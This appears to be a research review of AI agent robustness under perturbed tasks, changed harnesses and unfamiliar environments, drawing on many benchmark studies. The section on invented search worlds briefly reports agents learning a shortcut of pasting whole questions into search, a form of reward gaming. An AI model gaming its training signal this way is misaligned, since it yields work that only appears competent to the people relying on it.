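| Log-odds lost | 0.43 | 0.63 | Weak |

A third way to measure a drop in performance, besides percentage points and log-odds, is the share of the original success rate that is lost. It suits someone who wants to know how much of the work an agent now does successfully will fail.

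Measuring robustness by the share of successes lost tends to favour strong models, though. If a change takes 0.5 off every model's log-odds, a model at 20% falls to 13% and loses about a third of its successes, while a model at 80% falls to 71% and loses about a ninth. The stronger model looks three times as robust, even though the change reduced both models' odds by the same factor. Measuring the loss in percentage points has a different bias, because the same loss in log-odds produces a smaller drop near 0% and 100%.

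These disagreements occur in real data. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group. When GPT-6 Astra was moved from OpenAI's Codex harness to Anthropic's Claude Code, its success rate fell from 64.7% to 55.4%. The much weaker GPT-6 Luna fell from 21.3% to 15.1%. Astra lost more percentage points (9.3 against 6.2), but Luna lost a larger share of its successes (29% against 14%). Measured in log-odds, their losses were almost equal (0.39 for Astra and 0.42 for Luna).

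Comparing models that have the same original score avoids the problem, because all three measures then rank them in the same order.

### Effective robustness

Image-recognition researchers faced this problem before agents existed, and they solved it by comparing each model's new score with the one its original score predicts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on new photographs and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the new photographs, but its lead has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 1.

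They tested 204 models, plotted accuracy on the new photographs against accuracy on the original ones, and fitted a line through the models with no special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed test − accuracy predicted from the original test

Suppose ordinary models lose 0.6 in log-odds on the new photographs. A model at 80% should then fall to 69%, and one at 90% to 83%. The first model in the example is 6 points above its prediction and the second is 7 points below.

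On one set of new photographs, the line relating original accuracy to new accuracy explained almost all of the variation in new accuracy. Better models did better on the new photographs, but mostly by no more than the line predicted. Most techniques intended to increase robustness did not raise models above the line either. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which put the best of those models 1 to 2 points above it.

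Effective robustness can be misleading on its own. Some models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images were 6.7 points above the line on a test of neighbouring video frames. But on average their accuracy on that test was 8.5 points lower than without this training, because the training had lowered their original accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore say a technique should also raise accuracy on the changed test.

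*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 models and several kinds of image. Straight lines again fitted most of the shifts when the axes were rescaled with a transformation similar to log-odds. Tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital were a clear exception. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one.

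On log-odds axes, a slope of 1 for such a line means every model loses the same amount, and a steeper slope means stronger models lose less. There is less reason to expect a single line for agents, because most of the image models had learned from the same data set, whereas companies train agents on different and mostly undisclosed data.

### The argument that scale closes the gap

Larger models have learned from more varied text, so fewer conditions should be new to them, and they should be better at working out what a user wants from unfamiliar wording. A model that succeeded at every task, changed or not, would have no gap between its performance on the original and changed versions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, discuss this as an objection to measuring reliability separately from accuracy. They reply that it holds only at perfect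 accuracy, which current agents are far from on realistic tests. Until models reach perfect accuracy, the gap could shrink steadily as they improve, or it could grow before it shrinks.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested the argument on models of different sizes from the same families. They took 199 short tasks, each needing a correct tool call, and changed them in 22 ways based on documented failures. The changes fall into four groups:

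- rewording, including typing errors and paraphrased tool descriptions
- decoy tools, such as a second tool with the same name as the right one
- misleading tool details, such as a wrong tool whose name ends in "Fast"
- tool faults, where the first call returns an error and the model gets another turn

The table gives the points that each model lost.

| Model and billions of parameters | Original score | Rewording | Decoy tools | Misleading details | Tool faults |
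|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 | 67.3% | 1.9 | 17.1 | 40.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3, 14 | 74.9% | 3.9 | 14.3 | 46.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3, 32 | 75.4% | 2.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| LoopTool, 8 | 71.4% | 4.9 | 17.3 | 42.9 | 29.6 |
| LoopTool, 32 | 77.9% | 3.4 | 12.0 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| MUA-RL, 8 | 67.8% | 2.3 | 15.6 | 40.1 | 22.9 |
| MUA-RL, 14 | 62.8% | 1.1 | 9.0 | 33.4 | 20.2 |
| MUA-RL, 32 | 68.3% | 2.8 | −1.0 | 39.7 | 21.8 |

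Larger models coped better with decoy tools in all three families, but they did not consistently lose less from misleading details or tool faults. Each loss has a margin of error of about 7 points, so most of the differences between sizes could be chance. The strongest evidence against larger models being more robust comes from LoopTool. Its larger version began 6.5 points ahead of the smaller one but scored slightly lower under both misleading details and tool faults, so it lost more from each.

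Averaged across all the changed tasks, the largest model in each family still scored higher than the smallest. The larger model is therefore usually the better choice, but buyers should not expect its score to fall less on changed tasks than its original score suggests.

Tests with longer tasks give similar results. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on six kinds of customer-service and delivery work, with and without confusing users and faulty tools. The larger version lost more points in all six and a larger share of its successes in four. *Bench2Robust* (2026) injected failures into the work of seven models, and performance fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set. Two models that had scored about 90% on telecom support lost 20 to 21 points, so their failure rate roughly tripled. Qwen3-235B,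 about seven times as large as the largest models in the table, still lost 15.8 points on retail tasks.

The best contrary evidence comes from *CAVEAT* (2026), in which agents shop on websites designed to steer them towards worse purchases. At a low reasoning setting, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never made the best purchase, while GPT-5.5 made it 11.7% of the time. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the rate rose from zero for Luna, the lowest-scoring version, to 11.7% for Terra and 51.7% for Sol. More reasoning also recovered much of the performance lost to steering.

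That is a large improvement, and users of shopping agents would notice it. But these figures only measure success under changed conditions, which can rise without narrowing the gap with performance under the original conditions. The zeros also make the trend harder to read, because a model that never succeeds under steering could be close to succeeding or far from it. Even GPT-5.6-Sol did worse with steering than without it on the same decisions.

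### Loss plotted against capability

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested whether the trend appears across ten more recent models from seven developers. They used 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents (work in banking, consulting and law) and Toolathlon (work across everyday software applications). They altered the user's request, the written procedures, the notes carried over from earlier work, or the description of the tools. They changed each of these in three ways, by removing information, adding irrelevant information or inserting errors, which gave 12 versions of every task. They ran each version once per model in the same harness.

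The average model lost 21.8% of its original score on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues plotted the share of its score that each model lost against its rating on a general capability index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. More capable models tended to lose less on both benchmarks, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. Rank correlations between capability and robustness, calculated from the published figures, are about 0.3 and 0.4. With ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could have detected only a strong relationship.

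| Model | Capability index | APEX-Agents, original → changed | Toolathlon, original → changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 32.0 → 28.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 → 80.6 | 34.0 → 29.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 32.0 → 23.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 → 36.4 | 12.0 → 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 → 80.3 | 32.0 → 24.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 16.0 → 7.1 |
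| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 → 47.0 | 28.0 → 21.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 24.0 → 16.4 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 → 54.1 | 16.0 → 8.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 24.0 → 18.7 |

On each benchmark, the three most capable models lost less than half as large a share of their successes as the other models did. On Toolathlon, much of that advantage depends on measuring the loss as a share. The top three lost an average of 17% of their successes and the others 35%, but the average losses in points were closer, at 5.7 and 7.0.

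Models with equal original scores are easier to compare fairly. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both began at 64.0 on APEX-Agents, and Hunyuan, the less capable model, lost about a third as much as Qwen. Of the three models that began at 32.0 on Toolathlon, Claude Opus 5, the most capable, lost the least, but Kimi-K3 lost slightly more than the less capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A model's robustness on one benchmark also barely predicted its robustness on the other.

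Individual figures in this table are imprecise because each original score comes from only 25 runs. Hunyuan's original score of 16% on Toolathlon represents four solved tasks. If it had solved three, its loss would have been 31% of its successes instead of 48%. A lucky original score makes a model's loss look larger, and an unlucky one makes it look smaller. Kimi-K3's tiny loss on APEX-Agents may partly reflect bad luck, because its original score of 40.0 was the lowest of the ten, which is surprising for a model that ranks third in general capability. Buyers should therefore test robustness on their own kind of task, as Xu and colleagues recommend, and also run the unchanged tasks several times.

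### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 research tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answers earlier researchers had verified. They ran each task five times unchanged and then under three kinds of perturbation. They gave tools a 20% chance of failing, changed the format of tool names and data, and had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways. Their robustness score is accuracy under perturbation divided by the original accuracy, capped at 100%.

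Most models scored near the maximum for robustness to tool faults and format changes. Scores differed much more between models when instructions were reworded, and the newest models generally did modestly better. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern counterintuitive because models handled genuine technical failures well but could have trouble when a user reworded a request.

AgentRobustBench shows nearly the reverse, with large losses from faults and small ones from rewording. Differences between the two tests could explain this. Zhou and colleagues always returned an error on the first tool call, used mostly small models, and counted it as a failure if the model told the user that the tool wasn't working. Telling the user may be the sensible response to some of these errors, such as a refused login. Rabanser and colleagues' agents encountered faults less often and could keep working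 after them. Longer tasks also give an unusual phrase more chances to mislead an agent.

The main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, despite large gains in accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages robustness with consistency (whether repeated runs agree) and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results). Two of the three parts of robustness were already near their maximum, so robustness had little room to raise the average, and the lack of progress was mostly in other areas. Robustness generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

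The finding therefore supports measuring reliability separately from accuracy, but it is weak evidence that robustness has stopped improving. The robustness score is also a proportion, which favours accurate models, and it can't show how well newer models would cope with faults severe enough to lower their performance.

### Changes that agents don't notice

An agent can recover from a change only if it has some sign that the change has happened. Xu and colleagues read the records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a changed task after succeeding at the original. In 27 of them, the records contain no remark by the model that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In 13, the model's first error was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later work. It never flagged a possible change to its instructions, notes or tools.

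Small edits can do more harm than large ones. Hunyuan-3-High's success rate fell by 21 percentage points when Xu and colleagues gave it a false description of a tool, but by only 5 when they removed a tool. An agent soon discovers that a tool is missing, but a tool with a false description still runs and returns no error, so the agent has no reason to try another approach. Each figure comes from 19 cases, and the tasks differed between the groups, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

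*The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes a similar failure in agents that search for information. One false article at the top of the search results made accuracy collapse in every leading model tested, even though the truthful sources were still available. The agents searched about as much as before and remained highly confident in their answers, so an operator who used stated confidence to decide which answers to check would have missed most of these errors.

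Changing a task can also increase token use, which success rates don't measure. When Xu and colleagues changed the task, Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average. The typical run used about as many tokens as before, and a few very long runs accounted for the increase.

### Repeated runs and changed harnesses

Agents also fail tasks they have solved before, even when nothing has changed. ShellBench gives a good estimate of how often this happens because Koc and colleagues made 53,100 runs, attempting each task three times with every combination of model, harness and reasoning setting. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 62.5% of attempts. It solved 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times.

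These three figures imply that if Astra solves a task once, it has about a 14% chance of failing an identical second attempt. Some of the 30 failures that Xu and colleagues examined might therefore have happened without any perturbation. These chance failures don't bias the average robustness gap, since about as many tasks go from failure to success by chance. Some of the variation also comes from the scoring. ShellBench uses a language model to grade most tasks, and in one check the model gave both a pass and a fail to the same work in 6 of 40 cases.

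Switching the harness changes the model's instructions, tools and working conditions at once. On average, this made little difference in ShellBench, where the harnesses' mean scores ranged from 42.9% to 45.2%. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 6.2 points, less than half the 13.6 points that Guo and colleagues found in uncontrolled Terminal-Bench results. But the median gap was larger among the five strongest models, at 9.9 points.

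The averages combine large gains and large losses. Moving from Codex to Claude Code lowered the scores of the three OpenAI models by between 6 and 10 points each and raised those of the three Anthropic models by between 0.5 and 4.5. Models may do better in their own developer's harness because they trained in it or in something similar. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard fits this explanation. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in the neutral harness Terminus 2, and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. Familiarity can't explain all the differences, because in ShellBench the same move lowered the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 9.6 points and raised that of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 9.0.

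A harness can also change whether an agent satisfies a scoring rule without changing the quality of its main decision. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but only 152 passed. Most of the others failed only because they didn't name the files that supported the choice. GPT-6.1 Sol made this mistake in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored the whole benchmark without the rules about sources and outdated information, Codex rose from fourth to first among the harnesses.

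### Training under noise

If unfamiliarity causes part of the gap, training agents on disturbed tasks should reduce it. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces. Some of the simulated users were vague, changed their minds or included irrelevant details, and some of the tools failed or returned incomplete or false results. The next table compares the trained models' results on retail tasks with those of the same models before training and after similar training without these disturbances.

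| Parameters | Training | Original tasks | Noisy tasks | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | None | 35.3% | 24.1% | 11.2 | 32% |
| 8 billion | Without noise | 46.5% | 31.8% | 14.7 | 32% |
| 8 billion | With noise | 47.6% | 36.4% | 11.2 | 24% |
| 32 billion | None | 49.1% | 31.1% | 18.0 | 37% |
| 32 billion | Without noise | 58.6% | 37.7% | 20.8 | 36% |
| 32 billion | With noise | 60.3% | 43.2% | 17.1 | 28% |

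Training without noise raised the models' scores on both the original and the noisy tasks, but the share of the score lost to noise stayed almost the same. Adding noise to the training barely changed scores on the original tasks but raised scores on the noisy tasks by about 5 points. This is effective robustness in Taori and colleagues' sense, because the noisy score rose well beyond what the small gain on the original tasks would predict. However, the test noise resembles the training noise, so the result doesn't show that the models would be robust to other disturbances.

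Two other experiments tested that directly. In *Agentic-DPO* (2026), a small model trained on altered tool-use tasks was only 2.7 points less accurate on seven kinds of change absent from its training than on two that resembled its training. Zhou and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on reworded requests, decoy tools and misleading tool details, but never on tool faults. After training, misleading details lowered its score by 33.1 points instead of 45.0, and the unfamiliar tool faults lowered it by 23.1 instead of 31.5. Its score on unchanged tasks stayed about the same.

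The training helped with faults, apparently because the model learned to keep trying. In the records, it gave up after an error about 240 times, compared with 380 times for a model trained on unaltered tasks. Continuing to try is useful for many kinds of fault, but some of the extra attempts were wrong calls, and an agent that repeats a payment or a deletion can do more harm than one that stops.

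Transfer was weaker between other kinds of change. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on rewording and decoy tools, accuracy on tasks with misleading details rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. Adding misleading details to the training raised it to 30.3%.

Too much noise during training can make an agent perform worse. When Chen and colleagues added noise to every practice run, their model succeeded on 13.3% of noisy delivery tasks, compared with 16.0% after training without noise. Their full method, which added noise to at most half the runs and made it harder only once the model had adapted, reached 21.5%. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, got slightly better results from altering every example than from altering half. This may be because they edited fixed examples with known answers, whereas Chen and colleagues added noise to live tasks, where a badly confused agent rarely succeeds and so has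 little to learn from.

Training of this kind reduced some losses more than extra size did. Zhou and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model lost 33 points when tool details were misleading, while the 32-billion-parameter models they tested lost 37 to 51. These gains were measured in models with no more than 32 billion parameters, under simulated disturbances to familiar kinds of work, which are a milder test than an entirely new environment.

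## Transfer to unfamiliar environments and occupations

Transfer means using a skill learned in one setting to succeed in another. How much transfer to expect depends on what is new. An agent that can handle a shop renaming its tool for exchanging items may still fail in a shop where exchanges work differently, and may do even worse at auditing a shop's accounts.

### Three kinds of novelty

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, separate new tasks from new environments. They define an environment as a set of rules that fixes which actions are available, how the state changes, what the agent observes and what feedback it receives. A task is a goal within those rules, together with constraints, starting conditions and a way of checking success. The rules determine the probability

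P(o′, y | h, a)

that the agent next observes o′ and receives feedback y, given the history h and its action a. Two environments count as different only if some way of acting would reveal a difference in these probabilities. If the shop's engineers rewrite its database software but every tool still returns the same results, the agent faces nothing new. If they let the exchange tool run twice on one order, the rules have changed.

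A new occupation usually brings new tasks and new rules at the same time. It also changes what an agent needs to know and the standards people use to judge its work.

| Kind of novelty | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New task, known rules | The goal or the starting conditions | A customer wants to exchange a lamp instead of a keyboard |
| New rules | What actions do, or what the agent can see | The shop allows repeated exchanges, but each one cancels any pending refund |
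| New occupation | Expert knowledge and standards, usually with new tasks and rules | The agent audits the shop's accounts |

The boundaries are a matter of degree. For example, renaming a tool technically changes the rules, but the old plan still works once the agent finds the new name.

Zhang and colleagues argue that practice on more tasks in a few fixed environments can't replace practice in more environments, because it mainly strengthens skill under one set of rules. This is a position paper, so their argument depends on other people's experiments.

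### Leaked and heavily practised tests

A high score shows transfer only if the model wasn't trained on the test. Suppose a model solves 90% of the questions in its training data and 40% of similar new ones. If half of a benchmark has leaked into that data, the model scores 65% on the benchmark. The next model could score higher just because more of the benchmark has leaked.

Researchers commonly guard against memorised answers by using questions written after the model's training data ends or by keeping the questions private. A private test isn't perfectly safe when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the questions have to be sent there.

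Neither check catches heavy practice on similar questions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how such practice could have undermined the foundation's earlier benchmarks, in which a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one into the other. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve such puzzles, then train on the solutions that a program confirms. Repeating this millions of times covers most kinds of puzzle in the private test, as long as the private puzzles resemble the public ones.

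The foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those colours match the benchmark's colour code, but the prompt didn't name the benchmark or mention colours. This shows that the model knew the format well, but not that any private puzzle leaked.

Competition results suggest that practice can greatly improve scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the test's private puzzles rose from 24% to 91% in a year. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 36% on the competition's public leaderboard. A model that small can have little general knowledge to draw on, so direct practice must be enough to solve a good part of the test.

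### Training on one puzzle and testing on another

Controlled experiments avoid the problem because the researchers know exactly what the model was trained on. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The models received the board as rows of symbols.

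Perplexity was used to measure how unfamiliar the Sokoban boards were to a model. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between as it predicts each piece of a text. Each Sokoban square can hold one of seven symbols, so random guessing would give a perplexity of 7. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters had a perplexity of 164, much worse than random guessing. Adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets in words lowered this to about 20.

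Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the model's success rate on single attempts from 16.3% to 25.6%, but lowered its chance of at least one success in eight attempts from 47.3% to 34.0%. The model had become better at one kind of solution and stopped trying others. Both measures rose in a simulated household and a simulated shop, whose descriptions read like ordinary English.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues got much better results when they supplied the coordinates and, before the reinforcement learning, taught the model to predict the board after each move. The model then solved 59.8% of the small puzzles, which had one box on a six-by-six grid. The next table shows how a model trained this way did in other settings, including FrozenLake, a different game in which the player crosses a frozen grid without falling into holes.

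| Test | Trained on small Sokoban | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 10×10 with two boxes: one attempt | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Same, at least once in eight | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| FrozenLake: one attempt | 15.9% | 17.2% |
| Same, at least once in eight | 49.2% | 49.2% |

On the larger Sokoban puzzles, the comparison model had trained on those puzzles directly, so the result counts as transfer. The transfer was very small, though, because the model solved most small puzzles but failed 99% of the large ones. On FrozenLake, the comparison is with the model before any training, and learning Sokoban made no useful difference. Each figure comes from a single training run, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

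General ability helped far more than training on a different game. GPT-OSS-20B, a larger general-purpose model with no special training in either game, solved 69% of FrozenLake puzzles and 46% of the small Sokoban puzzles. The study therefore supports the claim that training under one set of rules transfers poorly to another, but it can't show how well a highly capable model would transfer what it learns.

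### Search agents trained in invented worlds

Practice carried over much better in an experiment where the rules stayed the same. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained four models of about three to seven billion parameters to search collections of articles about fictional people. A program wrote the articles from templates and generated questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?" To answer this, an agent has to look up Alice, then her parent, then the parent's friend. Other questions have up to seven links. The training used about 55,000 questions and rewarded only the final answer.

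The trained agents did as well in a newly invented world as in their training world of the same size, at every level of difficulty. They did slightly worse in a world ten times as large, where searches returned more irrelevant articles. They can't have memorised the answers, because the new worlds shared no facts with the old one. However, this only tested new tasks under known rules, because the search tool and the style of the articles stayed the same.

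The skill also transferred to real articles, which were a bigger change. Kabra and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 44 to 64 on HotpotQA, an older test that uses Wikipedia, and from 16 to 35 on FRAMES, a newer one that needs longer searches.

The study also compared training in invented worlds with the same amount of training on real questions. On three tests that used the same 2018 edition of Wikipedia as the real training questions, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 56.7 after real training and 52.2 after training in invented worlds. On tests built from later editions, it did better after training in invented worlds. The advantage of real training also shrank for the other models on these later tests, but only the Qwen models did better with invented worlds.

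One explanation is that real questions let a model rely on facts it already knows. SynthWorlds, a pair of tests, checks this by asking questions with the same structure about real and invented things. Remembered facts help only with the real version, so the gap between the two scores measures how much a model depends on memory.

| Model | Before training: real, invented | After training in invented worlds: real, invented |
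|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7, 9.9 | 34.6, 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6, 15.6 | 39.1, 40.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6, 3.8 | 30.8, 27.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.3, 10.3 | 26.7, 18.3 |

The gap disappeared for both Qwen models, but it barely changed for Llama and grew for Phi by less than the margin of error. Training on real questions widened Qwen2.5-3B's gap from 8 points to 11. Training on invented worlds can therefore teach some models, but not all, a search skill that doesn't depend on memory.

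Harder practice didn't always help. When Kabra and colleagues added conditions to the practice questions, such as a friend "whose hobby is reading", agents learned to paste the whole question into the search box. The rare details led straight to the right article, so the agents stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real tests.

### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is the best-known test of how agents handle unfamiliar rules. An agent plays games on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, with at most seven kinds of action, including an undo button and a click on any square. Nobody tells it the goal or what the actions do. Each game has several levels, which combine rules that the player must discover. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike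 existing video games.

There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different rules, to counter the kind of practice that affected its earlier tests. It does not count scores on the public games. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying moves recorded from people.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, the agent earns

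(h/a)²

up to a limit slightly above 1, and later levels count for more. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25%. The foundation stops a run at five times the human number, so any level an agent finishes earns at least about 4%. The best score at launch was 0.5%, so that model could have finished at most about an eighth of the levels, allowing for their weights.

The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by people, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. This does not imply that most people could finish them all.

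| Model, in order of publication | Standard harness | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The early models often failed because they relied on experience that didn't apply. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, they sometimes mistook a new game for one they already knew. In other cases, they saw what an action did but didn't work out the general rule behind it.

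ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could finish the games. Astra achieved this result in a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories, whereas the standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write.

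Memory seems to explain most of the difference between the two harnesses. Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning saved, even at the setting with no extra reasoning, but only 62.7% in the standard harness at the highest reasoning setting. The rules were equally unfamiliar in both harnesses, so a low score in the standard harness may reflect poor note-taking more than an inability to learn new rules.

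### Skill or practice

The reason the scores rose so quickly is less clear. ARC-AGI-3's format became public before developers finished their later models, so they could have trained those models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* makes this case about Claude Opus 5, whose score of 30.2% was nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better logical reasoning, and Anthropic didn't explain it.

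Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, suggest that practice on similar games contributed to Opus 5's gains on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. In a game built from common rules, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined its rules in an unusual way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of the same type, although the results don't show what Anthropic used for training.

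Preparing for a specific test can produce a high score. Faisal reports that the winner of a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, where teams build systems for the test, scored 72.6%. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's standard result, though the two scores come from different private games. Software built for some games can help with others, but not reliably. The foundation asked researchers to design harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a fourth game but left it at 0% on a fifth.

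Even with practice, an agent has to work out each private game's rules as it plays. The scores are good evidence that the best models can now do this in small, predictable games, but weaker evidence of how they perform elsewhere. ARC Prize itself says the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### Time horizons in different kinds of work

Forecasters often assume that AI performance in new domains lags behind software but follows the same path. This can mean that every domain improves at the same rate after a fixed delay, or only that every domain improves exponentially at its own rate. A fixed delay eventually stops being important, but if a domain improves more slowly than software, the gap between them keeps growing.

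METR's 2025 comparison of nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software found that time horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software tasks, but were about 50 times shorter. This fits the idea that computer use trails software tasks by a fixed delay. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was nearly two years behind.

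METR estimated that its measure of self-driving performance doubled only about every 20 months. In that time, a domain that doubles every four months grows 32-fold, so the ratio between the two grows 16-fold. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. Its results therefore support exponential growth in each domain better than a fixed delay between domains.

METR's comparison of AI progress across domains is uncertain. It had only an overall score for OSWorld, the main computer-use benchmark, so it had to assume how quickly success fell as tasks got longer. It also had too few domains where AI can complete only short tasks to know whether such domains usually catch up or stall. Researchers may build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would leave out the slowest domains. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations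 in the United States, use skills that these benchmarks hardly test.

Computer use has kept improving since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about half as long per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. We can't tell from these scores whether computer use's two-year lag has narrowed, because we don't have human times for the new tasks.

### Tests across occupations

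Newer benchmarks sample occupations more systematically. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) starts from the US government's list of 867 detailed occupations and selects 117 occupation codes with work that an agent could do through a computer. It groups these by field, method and type of product, then adds some kinds of work too new for the official list, for a total of 55 areas. This is much broader than software, but it still leaves out most of the listed occupations.

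GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, covers fewer fields in more depth. Its eleven areas include chip design, biology, trading, law and finance. Agents work in simulated offices, with a default limit of eight hours per task. Under30CEO, a business site, reports that the best model passed only 12% overall and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

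An agent can fail a task from an unfamiliar occupation for reasons other than unfamiliarity. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files. It might fail because it doesn't understand private equity, because it misses a file, or because it makes an error somewhere in a long task. Only the first is a failure to transfer skill to a new occupation. SemiAnalysis could separate the causes by giving agents the same deal with the relevant pages already selected.

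The name of a field does not reliably predict how well an agent will do in it. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single attempts on FinancialAuditBench, which tests financial work. On GDPx, the leading model varied by field. Opus 5.5 was strongest overall and led in trading and chip design, Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and software engineering, and GPT-6 Astra led in materials science. If general capability alone determined performance, the same model would lead in almost every field. Some of the variation does not reflect skill, because safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity.

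### The Remote Labor Index

The strongest evidence that agents' performance on new kinds of work can catch up quickly comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of the same name. Agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and the index measures how often evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

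The odds of success implied by the best score rose about 27-fold in 13 months (3.3 in log-odds), so GDPx may be a poor guide to how agents will do a year from now. Its 12% figure also predates Anthropic's results for Fable 5.2, which scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5 on freelance projects.

The rise in the score doesn't show how much of the skill transferred from other work. Developers could have raised the score by improving their models generally, training them on freelance-style projects, or giving them better tools for the file types involved. Keeping the test projects private would not distinguish these causes, because developers can hire freelancers to produce similar projects for training.

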